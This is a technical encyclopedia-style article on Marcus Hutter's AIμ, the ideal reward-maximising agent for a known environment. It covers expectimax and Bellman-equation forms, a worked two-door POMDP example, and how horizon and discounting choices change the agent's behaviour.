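# AIμ: Hutter's optimal agent for a known environment

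## The agent, its environment and the definition of AIμ

AIμ (read "A-I-mu") is a mathematical model of an ideal decision-maker. It acts in an environment whose probabilities it already knows, and at every step it takes the action that leads to the highest expected total of future rewards. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, as the first step towards AIXI, which follows the same rule but replaces the known probabilities with a universal guess. Nobody could build AIμ for the real world, because nobody knows the world's exact probabilities. The model defines the best that any agent could do if it knew them.

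### The interaction loop

An agent and an environment take turns in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k = (o_k, r_k)$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ (a single bit, say, or a camera image) and a reward $r_k$ (a number). The cycles continue until cycle $m$, where $m$ is the agent's lifetime. The history $h_{<k} = a_1 e_1 \dots a_{k-1} e_{k-1}$ lists all actions and percepts before cycle $k$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. In the theory an agent is its policy, and its inner workings do not matter.

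One of Hutter's examples is a long run of chess games with one move per cycle. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of each game that it wins without an illegal move, and 0 in every other cycle. An agent that maximized only the next reward would play badly, since almost no move is rewarded immediately. Adding small rewards for captured pieces would not fix this. The definition therefore adds up rewards over many cycles.

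Hutter pictured the agent and the environment as Turing machines (idealised computers) that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, where the environment reads them, and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each machine also has a working tape that the other cannot read, and neither can read a symbol before the other has written it. The two roles are symmetric except that the environment gives the agent a reward. Hutter's reason for this is that humans will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

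The letters have changed since that paper:

| Meaning | Current symbol | Symbol in April 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| action | $a_k$ | $y_k$ (output) |
| percept | $e_k$ | $x_k$ (input) |
| observation | $o_k$ | $x'_k$ |
| reward | $r_k$ | $c_k$ (credit) |
| policy | $\pi$ | $p$ |
| value (expected sum of rewards) | $V$ | $C$ |
| lifetime | $m$ | $T$ |

### From one known environment to a known distribution

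Hutter built the definition in two stages, starting with an environment that contains no chance at all. Such an environment is a function $q$ that turns any sequence of actions into a sequence of percepts. A policy $\pi$ and an environment $q$ together produce exactly one history, and the reward collected from cycle $k$ to cycle $m$ is just a sum over that history:

$$V^{\pi q}_{km} = r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m .$$

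The best policy $\pi^*$ is the one with the largest $V^{\pi q}_{1m}$. Anyone who knows $q$ can find it by brute force if the set of actions and the lifetime are finite. With two actions and ten cycles, there are 1,024 action sequences to try. Hutter writes that the unrealistic assumption of a completely known deterministic environment "has simply trivialized everything".

From any later cycle onward, $\pi^*$ also collects at least as much as any other policy that has produced the same history so far, so an optimal plan stays optimal for the rest of its own path. Hutter (2003) states the claim this way in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, correcting the April 2000 paper, which compared $\pi^*$ with all policies and was false as stated. For example, if the agent can have either 10 in cycle 1 and nothing afterwards, or nothing in cycle 1 and 5 in cycle 2, the best policy takes the 10, but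 the other policy earns more from cycle 2 onward.

The second stage replaces the single $q$ with a probability distribution $\mu(q)$ over deterministic environments. Each policy now has an expected total reward, the average of its totals in the various environments, weighted by $\mu$. AIμ is the policy that makes this average as large as possible:

$$\pi^{\mu} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_q \mu(q)\, V^{\pi q}_{1m} .$$

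Here $\arg\max$ means "the $\pi$ at which the maximum occurs"; if several policies tie, any fixed rule for choosing among them will do.

That is the functional form of the definition, and it is complete. To describe the agent in mid-life one more formula helps. After the history $h_{<k}$, some environments no longer fit what has happened. Let $Q_k$ be the set of those that do fit, meaning that they would have answered the actions $a_1 \dots a_{k-1}$ with exactly the percepts $e_1 \dots e_{k-1}$. The value of policy $\pi$ from cycle $k$ on is then

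$$V^{\pi\mu}_{km}(h_{<k}) = \frac{\sum_{q \in Q_k} \mu(q)\, V^{\pi q}_{km}}{\sum_{q \in Q_k} \mu(q)} .$$

Dividing by the denominator rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule in its simplest case, where the evidence either fits a hypothesis or rules it out.

The April 2000 paper defines the agent through this second formula. In cycle $k$ the agent looks among the policies that agree with the actual history for the one with the highest value, outputs that policy's next action, receives a percept and starts again. Planning afresh in every cycle sounds different from choosing one policy at birth, but for a fixed last cycle $m$ the two give the same behaviour, as Hutter noted in 2003. The policy chosen at birth already contains an answer to every percept that might come. (If the last cycle that counts moves as the agent ages, the agreement can fail.)

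### The recursive form and the one-line form

Sums over whole environments suit theorems better than calculations. For calculations Hutter switched to the probability of percepts given actions. Adding the weights of all environments that answer the actions $a_{1:k}$ (short for $a_1 \dots a_k$) with the percepts $e_{1:k}$ gives

$$\mu(e_{1:k} \mid a_{1:k}) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:k}) = e_{1:k}} \mu(q) .$$

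The actions after the bar are inputs, and $\mu$ assigns no probability to them. Aslanides warns readers about this in *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates AIXI and related agents, because the notation looks like an ordinary conditional probability.

A function of this kind describes a sensible environment only if percepts never depend on actions still to come. Hutter calls such environments chronological and states the condition as a formula:

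$$\sum_{e_k} \mu(e_{1:k} \mid a_{1:k}) = \mu(e_{<k} \mid a_{<k}) \quad \text{for every } a_k .$$

Summing over the last percept leaves the probability of the earlier ones, which does not depend on $a_k$. An environment that always correctly displayed in cycle 1 the action the agent would take in cycle 2 would break this condition, because the probability of $e_1$ would change with $a_2$. An environment can still guess the next action from past ones without breaking it. Any distribution over the functions $q$ satisfies the condition, because each $q$ fixes its first $k-1$ percepts before it reads $a_k$.

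Dividing the probability of $e_{1:k}$ by that of $e_{<k}$ gives $\mu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)$, the chance of the next percept after a given history and action. With that, three lines define the value $V^*$ of acting optimally:

$$V^*(h_{1:m}) = 0$$

$$V^*(h_{<k}a_k) = \sum_{e_k} \big( r_k + V^*(h_{1:k}) \big)\, \mu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

$$V^*(h_{<k}) = \max_{a_k} V^*(h_{<k}a_k)$$

The value of a history is the value of the best action available after it, or zero once the last cycle, $m$, is over. The value of an action is the expected sum of the reward in the next percept and the value of the resulting history. AIμ therefore calculates values backwards from cycle $m$ to the present, then outputs the current action with the highest value.

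Substituting these lines into one another removes the recursion. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, a shorter paper from December of that year, takes the result as the definition of AIμ:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_k + \dots + r_m)\; \mu(e_{k:m} \mid h_{<k}\, a_{k:m})$$

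It is easiest to read from right to left.

- $\mu(e_{k:m} \mid h_{<k}\, a_{k:m})$ is the probability of one particular run of future percepts, given the actual history and one particular run of future actions.
- $(r_k + \dots + r_m)$ is the total reward in that run. The rewards are parts of the percepts, so the percepts determine the total.
- $\sum_{e_m}$ adds up over everything the last percept might be, which turns the product of reward and probability into an average.
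- $\max_{a_m}$ picks the last action that makes this average largest. It stands to the left of $\sum_{e_m}$ and to the right of all earlier sums, so the choice may depend on every percept up to $e_{m-1}$ but not on $e_m$.
- The same pair repeats for each earlier cycle, back to the present one, where $\arg\max_{a_k}$ returns the action itself instead of its value.

Computer scientists call this alternation of maximum and average expectimax. The order matters. In a constructed example, the agent sees a fair coin land in cycle 1 and names a side in cycle 2, with a reward of 1 for naming the right one. The sum over the coin's outcomes stands to the left of the maximum over answers, so the agent picks the right answer for each outcome and the value is 1. With the maximum in front, the formula would describe an agent that must commit to an answer before the toss, and the value would fall to 1/2.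 If the toss does come after the answer, the maximum belongs in front and the value is 1/2. Putting the sum first would then describe an agent that knows the outcome in advance.

### Why the two forms agree

The functional form searches over whole policies, whereas expectimax chooses one action at a time. Hutter proved that they select the same action for $k = 2$, $m = 3$, when one cycle has passed and two remain.

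With $a_1$ and $e_1$ fixed, only two features of a policy still matter. One is its action $a_2$. The other is its action in cycle 3, which may depend on the percept $e_2$ and is therefore a function, $a_3(\cdot)$. To work out the value of such a policy, group the environments in $Q_2$ by the percepts $e_2$ and $e_3$ that they would produce. All environments in a group yield the same reward $r_2 + r_3$, and their weights add up to a probability of percepts. The numerator of the value formula becomes

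$$\sum_{e_2, e_3} (r_2 + r_3)\; \mu(e_1 e_2 e_3 \mid a_1\, a_2\, a_3(e_2)) ,$$

and the denominator is $\mu(e_1 \mid a_1)$. Dividing turns $\mu$ into a probability conditional on the first cycle. The best policy therefore attains

$$\max_{a_2} \max_{a_3(\cdot)} \sum_{e_2} \sum_{e_3} (r_2 + r_3)\; \mu(e_2 e_3 \mid a_1 e_1\, a_2\, a_3(e_2)) .$$

This differs from expectimax in one respect: it maximises over the function $a_3(\cdot)$ before the sum over $e_2$, where expectimax maximises over the single action $a_3$ after it. The step that closes the gap is the identity

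$$\max_{f} \sum_{x} g(x, f(x)) = \sum_{x} \max_{a}\, g(x, a) .$$

The left side cannot exceed the right, because whatever $f$ is, each term $g(x, f(x))$ is at most $\max_a g(x,a)$. And the function that picks the best $a$ separately for each $x$ reaches the right side exactly. Put $e_2$ for $x$ and $a_3$ for $a$, and let $g$ be the sum over $e_3$. The expression becomes

$$\max_{a_2} \sum_{e_2} \max_{a_3} \sum_{e_3} (r_2 + r_3)\; \mu(e_2 e_3 \mid a_1 e_1\, a_2\, a_3) ,$$

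which is expectimax for two cycles. In plain words, choosing a complete set of contingency plans in advance is no better and no worse than waiting for the percept and then choosing well. It is a good deal more work, though. With three actions and ten possible percepts there are 59,049 functions to compare, against thirty pairs of a percept and an action.

Hutter left out the general case because the notation gets messy. The proof for any $k$ and $m$ only repeats the same exchange of maximum and sum for every remaining cycle. Hutter sets it as an exercise in his course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and gives the identity as the hint.

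### What the agent knows

AIμ knows the law $\mu$ that governs its environment, but not which outcomes will occur. In the coin example, it knows that the coin is fair but not how it will land. Aslanides calls AIμ the informed agent, a name that also appears in Hutter's slides. "Knows" here means only that $\mu$ occurs in the formula that selects the agent's actions.

In April 2000 Hutter offered two interpretations of $\mu$. The environment may be random, with $\mu$ giving the true probabilities, or it may be deterministic, with $\mu$ expressing incomplete information about which deterministic environment it is. Mixtures of the two are also possible, and Hutter says the choice makes no difference to the rest of the paper. For example, a sequence of $m$ fair coin tosses is mathematically equivalent to $2^m$ equally weighted fixed lists of heads and tails, one of which is the real one. After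 fewer than $m$ tosses, exactly half of the lists that match the results so far continue with heads. An agent that believes in chance therefore computes the same values and takes the same actions as an agent that believes in a hidden list.

AIμ is optimal in a different sense under each reading. If the chance is real, no policy could have a higher expected reward in that world, whatever anybody knew about the odds. If $\mu$ stands for incomplete information, AIμ does best on average over the worlds that the information leaves open, and someone who knew the actual world could do better. By 2003 Hutter had settled on real chance for AIμ, with $\mu$ as the true stochastic behaviour of the environment, and kept the language of belief for agents that do not know $\mu$. According to a footnote in Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*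 (2002), readers who reject objective probabilities altogether may take the true environment to be deterministic.

The 2002 paper also calls AIμ's policy the "(infeasible) Bayes-optimal policy". It is Bayes-optimal because it maximises expected reward under a stated distribution, here the true one, and infeasible because an agent normally has no access to that distribution. Its optimality follows from its definition rather than from a theorem about the world. It is optimal only on average, so another agent can get lucky and earn more reward in a single run. Aslanides instead calls AIμ "μ-optimal" and keeps "Bayes-optimal" for the agent that plans with a weighted average of candidate environments.

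### The finiteness assumptions

In 2003 Hutter listed conditions that guarantee the maxima and sums above exist: the sets of possible percepts and actions are finite, rewards lie between 0 and some upper limit, and the horizon $m$ is finite.

Finitely many percepts, or bounded rewards, make the averages well defined. Finitely many actions ensure that a best action exists; with infinitely many actions giving rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, there would always be a better one. The finite horizon avoids a sum of rewards that does not converge. AIμ does not require rewards to be nonnegative; Hutter needed that condition only for a later version of AIXI with bounded computing time. Many of the theorems still hold when some of these conditions are relaxed.

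If $\mu$ is also computable, a program can in principle compute AIμ's action in every cycle. But Hutter had in mind an agent at least as complex as a human being, with a lifetime of around $2^{32}$ cycles and about $2^{65536}$ possible action-percept pairs in each, and no computer will ever search a tree of that size.

### Old theory in a new form

Hutter's April 2000 paper says of AIμ, "There is nothing remarkable or new here", and calls it the essence of sequential decision theory, the established mathematics of choosing actions one after another under uncertainty. The 2003 report repeats the remark and adds that the theory appears "in a new form".

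Textbook decision theory usually starts from a set of states that the environment can revisit. Hutter instead used the complete history as the state, which turns the familiar Bellman equations into the recursion above. A history only gets longer, so no state ever recurs, or as Hutter put it, "Every moment in the universe is unique!" Methods that rely on seeing the same state many times therefore can't be used. But the definition doesn't have to assume that the environment's rules stay constant, that only the recent past matters, or that the agent can observe everything relevant. It also represents all knowledge of the environment with a single symbol, so replacing $\mu$ with the mixture $\xi$ turns AIμ into AIXI without changing the rest of the formula. This matters little for AIμ itself, but the construction of AIXI depends on it.

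The wording settled over about five years. The April 2000 paper had the agent maximise "credit" and gave the expectimax line only after the functional and recursive forms. The December paper used "rewards" and "values" and reduced the definition to three equations. The 2003 report set out AIμ in a numbered definition under that name and wrote $o_k$ for observations. Springer published the hardcover of Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2004) on 12 October 2004 with a copyright date of 2005, so citations use both years. Its fourth chapter, "Agents in Known Probabilistic Environments", covers AIμ. Hutter's web page for *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) uses $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$, the letters now in common use. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), is a textbook of about 500 pages for late undergraduates. They describe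 it as both a prequel and a sequel to the earlier book, with a gentler introduction to the prerequisites and an account of the work done since.

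## A prize behind one of two doors: expectimax, Bellman equations, MDPs and POMDPs

A small constructed example shows how the definition determines the agent's choices. A prize is behind the left or the right door, with probability 1/2 each, and never moves. In every cycle the agent can look, open the left door or open the right door. Looking gives a reward of 0 and a signal, "left" or "right", which is correct with probability 0.8, independently each time. Opening a door gives a reward of 1 if the prize is there and 0 if not, and every reward after that is 0. The agent knows all of this, because it knows $\mu$, but it does not know where the prize is.

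The prize's position is not part of the history, so $\mu$ averages over it. The chance that a look returns "left" and opening the left door then gives reward 1 is $1/2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The chance that a look returns "left" and the left door is empty is $1/2 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. After the signal "left", opening the left door therefore gives reward 1 with probability $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$.

### Computing the values

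With a lifetime of one cycle, opening either door is worth 0.5 and looking is worth 0, so the value is 0.5. With two cycles the tree looks like this:

- **Open a door in cycle 1.** The expected reward is 0.5, and nothing can follow. Value: 0.5.
- **Look in cycle 1.** Two branches follow, each with probability 1/2.
  - After "left", opening left is worth 0.8, opening right 0.2 and looking again 0. The maximum is 0.8.
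  - After "right", the same numbers apply with the doors exchanged. The maximum is again 0.8.
  - The average over the two signals is 0.8.

The maximum at the root is 0.8. AIμ looks, then opens the door that the signal named.

A third cycle leaves room for a second look. The two signals agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and the prize is then behind the named door with probability $0.64/0.68 = 16/17$, or about 0.94. With probability 0.32 they disagree, and the odds are back to even. Looking twice and then opening a door is worth

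$$0.68 \times \tfrac{16}{17} + 0.32 \times \tfrac12 = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 ,$$

exactly as much as looking once. The second signal can strengthen the first or cancel it, but it can never make the other door the better choice, so it doesn't help an agent that must open a door straight afterwards.

With four cycles, an agent whose first two signals disagree still has two cycles left. It then faces the two-cycle problem again, which is worth 0.8 rather than 0.5, so the total rises to $0.64 + 0.32 \times 0.8 = 0.896$. This is also the probability that the majority of three signals is correct.

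| Lifetime | Open a door at once | Look first | Value | What AIμ does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | opens either door |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | looks, then opens the named door |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | looks; a second look neither helps nor hurts |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.896 | 0.896 | looks twice, and a third time if the signals disagree |

### Why the agent looks

Suppose the agent had to fix both actions of a two-cycle life in advance. The two maxima would then stand in front of the two sums:

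$$\max_{a_1} \max_{a_2} \sum_{e_1} \sum_{e_2} (r_1 + r_2)\, \mu(e_1 e_2 \mid a_1 a_2) = 0.5 .$$

"Look, then open left" and "look, then open right" each succeed half the time, because the second action doesn't depend on the signal. Opening a door at once does no better. Expectimax gives 0.8 because it maximises over $a_2$ separately for each signal. Unlike in the earlier coin toss, the agent's first action here determines whether it receives a signal.

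No term in the formula rewards information. Some learning algorithms add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying unfamiliar things, but AIμ looks only because looking raises the expected number of prizes. It stops when another look would not increase its expected total reward. If each look subtracted $c$ from the reward, the agent with two cycles would look only for $c$ below 0.3, the difference between 0.8 and 0.5. With three cycles, it would not look a second time for any positive $c$.

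*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the same feature in robot planning. Its framework does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most actions do both. For example, stopping to ask for directions informs a robot but also delays it, and driving into a wall moves the robot but also shows it that the corridor is a dead end.

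The agent in this example already knows the rules and only has to find out where the prize is. Learning an unknown $\mu$ is a different problem, which the heaven and hell example covers later.

### The same problem as a POMDP

In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the agent always sees the current state, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on that state and the action. If the doors were glass, the two-door problem would be an MDP with value 1 at every lifetime. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, has the same kind of states, but the agent receives only observations that depend on them. The two-door problem is a POMDP with three states: prize on the left, prize on the right, and game over. It is a milder version of a classic test problem, *Tiger*, in which one door hides treasure and the other a tiger, and listening for the tiger lowers the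 agent's reward and sometimes gives the wrong answer.

The standard solution replaces the history with a belief state, a probability for each possible state of the world. Here, until a door is open, one number is enough: $b$, the probability that the prize is on the left. It starts at 0.5. After the signal "left", Bayes' rule changes it to

$$b' = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)} ,$$

and after "right" the 0.8 and the 0.2 change places. One "left" takes $b$ from 0.5 to 0.8, a second takes it to 16/17, and a "right" after a single "left" brings it back to 0.5.

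Let $V_t(b)$ be the best expected reward with $t$ cycles left and no door open yet. In the last cycle the agent opens the likelier door, so $V_1(b) = \max(b,\, 1-b)$. With two cycles left it can also look first, and there are four ways to respond to the signal:

- open the named door, which is worth 0.8 whatever $b$ is;
- open the other door, worth 0.2;
- open left regardless, worth $b$;
- open right regardless, worth $1-b$.

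Hence $V_2(b) = \max(b,\, 1-b,\, 0.8)$. The value of each plan is a straight line when plotted against $b$, and $V_2$ is the upper edge of these lines. For any finite number of steps, the value function is the upper surface of finitely many flat pieces, one for each useful plan. Kaelbling and colleagues use this shape in their algorithm, which can discard plans such as "open the other door" that are nowhere best.

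The values at $b = 0.5$ follow quickly. Looking always moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.8 or to 0.2, which are mirror images with equal value, so looking with $t$ cycles left is worth $V_{t-1}(0.8)$:

$$V_2(0.5) = V_1(0.8) = 0.8, \qquad V_3(0.5) = V_2(0.8) = 0.8,$$

$$V_4(0.5) = V_3(0.8) = 0.68\, V_2(\tfrac{16}{17}) + 0.32\, V_2(0.5) = 0.896 .$$

These are the same numbers as in the tree. They have to agree because the belief is what Kaelbling and colleagues call a sufficient statistic. Once the agent has the belief, the rest of the history adds no information about the current state.

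To choose the best action, the agent needs to know how probable each state is, not just which is most probable. Beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 both favour the left door, but with two cycles left the agent should look in the first case (a value of 0.8, against 0.51 for opening the door immediately) and gains nothing by looking in the second. The best action also depends on the number of cycles left. At $b = 0.8$ the agent opens the door if it has one cycle left, but with three left it looks again, since $V_3(0.8) = 0.896$ exceeds the 0.8 it would get by opening immediately.

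When the state can change, the update must also account for the effect of the agent's actions. In an example from the same paper, a robot stands on one of four squares in a row, and only the third square, the goal, looks different from the others. The robot starts with equal belief that it is on each of the other three. Each attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot west, but the robot stays put if a wall blocks it. Not seeing the goal after a move is also evidence about where the robot is. After one attempt without seeing the goal, its beliefs for squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second, they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

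The expected reward for opening the left door is $b$, so the agent appears to earn reward just for believing that the prize is on the left. Kaelbling and colleagues answer that the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world, so $b$ is the frequency with which the prize would be there after such a history. This answer depends on knowing $\mu$, because an agent with a wrong model could assign high values to its actions and still win few prizes.

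### Histories as states

The Bellman equations, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, express the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. In the version that Hutter used in April 2000, the utility $U(i)$ of a state $i$ includes the reward $R(i)$ for being there:

$$U(i) = R(i) + \max_a \sum_j M^a_{ij}\, U(j) .$$

Here $M^a_{ij}$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $i$ to state $j$. Hutter showed that AIμ fits this equation under the following translation:

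| Bellman equation | AIμ |
|---|---|
| state $i$ | complete history $h_{<k}$ |
| next state $j$ | the history one cycle longer, $h_{<k} a_k e_k$ |
| transition probability $M^a_{ij}$ | $\mu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)$, or 0 if $j$ does not extend $i$ by action $a$ and one percept |
| reward $R(i)$ | $r_{k-1}$, the last reward in the history |
| utility $U(i)$ | $r_{k-1} + V^*(h_{<k})$ |

Substituting the right-hand column into the equation and subtracting $r_{k-1}$ from both sides gives the recursion for $V^*$. $U$ and $V^*$ differ only in that $U$ includes the reward that has just arrived, while $V^*$ starts with the next one.

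A history never recurs, even when the agent returns to an earlier belief. In the two-door problem, the belief is 0.5 both at the start and after "look, left, look, right", but the two histories are different states.

AIμ treats whole histories as states, so it needs neither stationarity (rules that stay the same over time) nor the Markov property (the latest percept and the next action are enough to determine the odds of what follows). The two-door problem lacks the Markov property. Another look returns "left" with probability 0.68 after a single "left", 13/17 (about 0.76) after two, and 0.5 after "right, left", even though the latest percept is the same in all three cases. Remembering a fixed number of recent percepts would not restore the property in a long life, because an early signal is as informative as a late one.

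### What merging histories saves

In the full expectimax tree, every action branches into every percept, so each cycle multiplies the number of paths by $|A||E|$, the number of actions times the number of percepts. After $m$ cycles there are $(|A||E|)^m$ paths. The two-door problem has three actions and four percepts: the two signals with reward 0, and a blank observation with reward 0 or 1 after a door opens. A lifetime of four cycles therefore has $12^4 = 20{,}736$ paths. Many have probability zero and can be left out, but the number still grows exponentially.

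In an MDP most of this work is repetition. Suppose that each percept shows the current state $s$, and that the odds of the next percept depend only on $s$ and the action. In the last cycle, two histories that end in the same state then offer the same choices with the same odds, so they have the same value. If that holds with $t-1$ cycles left, it also holds with $t$ left, because the agent faces the same odds of reaching states whose values are already equal. One number per state and remaining lifetime therefore replaces all the histories that end there:

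$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big] ,$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that $s'$ comes next. Calculating these numbers for one cycle takes about $|S|^2|A|$ multiplications, where $|S|$ is the number of states, and for a whole life about $m|S|^2|A|$. In a constructed case with ten states, four actions, rewards fixed by the state and a lifetime of 20, that is 8,000 multiplications. The full tree has $40^{20}$ paths, or roughly $10^{32}$.

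A belief state allows the same kind of merging when the agent cannot see the state. In the two-door problem, $b$ depends only on how many more signals have named the left door than the right. Twenty looks can produce 1,048,576 different sequences of signals but only 21 different beliefs. In general, though, beliefs can take infinitely many values, and in some POMDPs nearly every history leads to a new one. Planners can keep track of plans instead of beliefs, but the number of plans can grow very quickly. In the simplest method that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, if $n$ plans are useful for $t-1$ steps, the number of candidate plans for $t$ steps is $n$ raised to the power of the number of observations, times the number of actions. Their algorithm avoids generating the whole list, but some problems are still too hard for it.

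Hutter saw little need for merging, and in 2003 he called the explicit one-line formula "more natural and useful here" than a "pseudo-recursive Bellman equation form". This seems right as a remark about definitions, because a Bellman equation saves no work when no state recurs, and the explicit form makes it easy to replace $\mu$ with $\xi$.

The argument about computation is weaker. In April 2000 Hutter wrote that there is no obvious "universal similarity relation" on histories that would allow an effective reduction of the state space, and by December had concluded from this that such a reduction "is impossible". That may be fair for an agent that has to cope with every environment, but AIμ has only one environment and knows its law. Two histories of equal length can share a value whenever $\mu$ gives both the same odds for all future percepts under all future actions. This relation depends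 on $\mu$, so it isn't universal, and it may be hard to compute or may merge nothing. In the two-door problem, though, it merges a million sequences into 21 beliefs. The explicit formula is the better definition of AIμ, but it makes sense to look for states before calculating what AIμ does.

### Predicting a sequence and playing a game

For some environments, the formula reduces to a simpler rule. Hutter worked out several of these in April 2000, and two are familiar from other fields.

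The first is sequence prediction. A source produces bits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ with known probabilities that the agent cannot influence. The agent's action is a guess at the next bit, with a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. No separate observation is necessary, since the guess and the reward together reveal the bit. The value of a history is then

$$V^*(z_{<k}) = \max_{a_k} \mu(z_k = a_k \mid z_{<k}) + \sum_{z_k} \mu(z_k \mid z_{<k})\, V^*(z_{1:k}) .$$

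The second term doesn't contain $a_k$. Whatever the agent guesses, it sees the same bit and faces the same future, so only the first term affects the choice. AIμ therefore predicts the more probable bit, whatever its horizon. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.7, it guesses 1 every time and is right 70 per cent of the time. Guessing 1 at random in only 70 per cent of cycles would lower that to 58 per cent.

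In the two-door problem, by contrast, an agent that looks only one cycle ahead opens a door blindly, because getting a signal means giving up a cycle. The result here depends on the agent learning the same thing whatever it guesses. With three symbols instead of two, a wrong guess leaves two possibilities open, so different guesses could reveal different things, and the argument holds only if the agent also observes the true symbol.

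The other case is a game like chess, in which two players move alternately, chance plays no part, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent's moves are its actions and the opponent's replies are its observations. All rewards are 0 until the end of the game, when the agent receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Suppose the opponent plays minimax, choosing the move that leads to the worst result for the agent on the assumption that the agent will then play as well as it can. Then $\mu$ gives probability 1 to that move and 0 to all others. Each sum in the expectimax formula has a single nonzero term, the one with the smallest value, so the sum becomes a minimum:

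$$\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_n} \sum_{e_n} \quad\text{turns into}\quad \max_{a_k} \min_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_n} \min_{o_n} ,$$

where $n$ is the last cycle of the game. If its horizon reaches that far, AIμ therefore plays minimax too.

AIμ does so because of what it knows about this opponent, not because of any built-in caution. In a constructed example, a safe move always leads to a draw, and a risky one loses to the correct reply but wins against any mistake. A minimax player chooses the safe move. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and $\mu$ specifies that the opponent errs 60 per cent of the time, the risky move has an expected value of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so AIμ takes it.

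Hutter extended the result to a series of games. If all games have the same length and do not affect one another, AIμ plays minimax in each of them, provided its horizon is at least one game long. If only the total number of moves is fixed, the length of one game affects how many more can be played. The stronger player then gains by keeping games short to fit in more wins, and may even prefer a quick draw to a slow win, while the weaker player tries to prolong them.

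## A prize that grows while the agent waits: horizons and discounting

AIμ adds up the rewards until cycle $m$ and counts them all equally. Someone has to choose $m$, and there are other ways to count future rewards. A constructed environment shows how much the choice matters. In every cycle the agent can wait, for a reward of 0, or take a prize. Taking it in cycle $k$ gives a reward of $k/(k+1)$, and every later reward is 0. The prize is therefore worth 1/2 in cycle 1, 2/3 in cycle 2 and 3/4 in cycle 3, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. The environment is deterministic, and the agent knows the rule. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) and *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) used almost the same environment.

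| How the agent counts future rewards | Weight of the reward in cycle $i$, seen from cycle $k$ | What it does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| lifetime of 10 cycles | 1 up to cycle 10, then 0 | takes the prize in cycle 10 | 10/11 |
| this cycle and the next | 1 for $i = k$ and $i = k+1$, then 0 | waits for ever | 0 |
| geometric discounting | $0.9^i$ | takes the prize in cycle 3 | 3/4 |
| quadratic discounting | $1/(i(i+1))$ | takes the prize in cycle 1 | 1/2 |
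| infinite lifetime, no discounting | 1 | has no best policy | – |

The first row shows AIμ as Hutter defined it. Waiting nine cycles carries no penalty, so the agent waits until the last cycle. With a lifetime of a million cycles, it would wait 999,999 times to raise its reward from 1/2 to almost 1. In April 2000 Hutter pointed out that people often prefer a good result now to a slightly better one much later. They also seldom know the lifetime in advance, since they may let a system run for longer if it performs well.

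### Looking a fixed distance ahead

An agent without a known lifetime could look ahead a fixed number of cycles from its current cycle, $k$. Many chess programs do this because searching to the end of the game would take too long. In the notation of Hutter's 2003 report, the last cycle that counts is $m_k = k + h - 1$, where $h$ is the horizon.

Suppose $h = 2$. In cycle 1 the agent can take 1/2, or wait and take 2/3 in cycle 2. It waits, planning to take the prize in cycle 2. In cycle 2 it can take 2/3, or wait and take 3/4 in cycle 3, which was beyond its horizon in cycle 1, and it waits again. The same choice comes up in every cycle, so the agent never takes the prize, although it always plans to take it in the next cycle.

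A longer horizon doesn't help, because with $h = 100$ the agent always plans to take the prize 99 cycles later and so never takes it. An agent with $h = 1$, which counts only the present reward, takes the prize immediately and does better than both. Lattimore and Hutter call the agent's endless delay an example of the worst behaviour that inconsistent planning can cause. They add that such serious trouble seems rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games have rewards like these.

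### Discounting

Discounting gives each reward a weight and lets the agent look ahead without limit. Let $\gamma_k \geq 0$ be the weight of the reward in cycle $k$, and let $\Gamma_k = \gamma_k + \gamma_{k+1} + \dots$ be the total weight from cycle $k$ on, which must be finite. In 2002 Hutter defined the discounted value of a policy $\pi$ as

$$V^{\pi\mu}_{k\gamma}(h_{<k}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k} \lim_{m\to\infty} \sum_{e_{k:m}} (\gamma_k r_k + \dots + \gamma_m r_m)\; \mu(e_{k:m} \mid h_{<k}\, a_{k:m}) ,$$

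where $\pi$ supplies the actions. Dividing by $\Gamma_k$ turns the sum into a weighted average of future rewards. It doesn't affect which policy is best, but without it every value would shrink towards zero as the agent aged. Weights of 1 up to cycle $m$ and 0 afterwards bring back the fixed lifetime, apart from this division.

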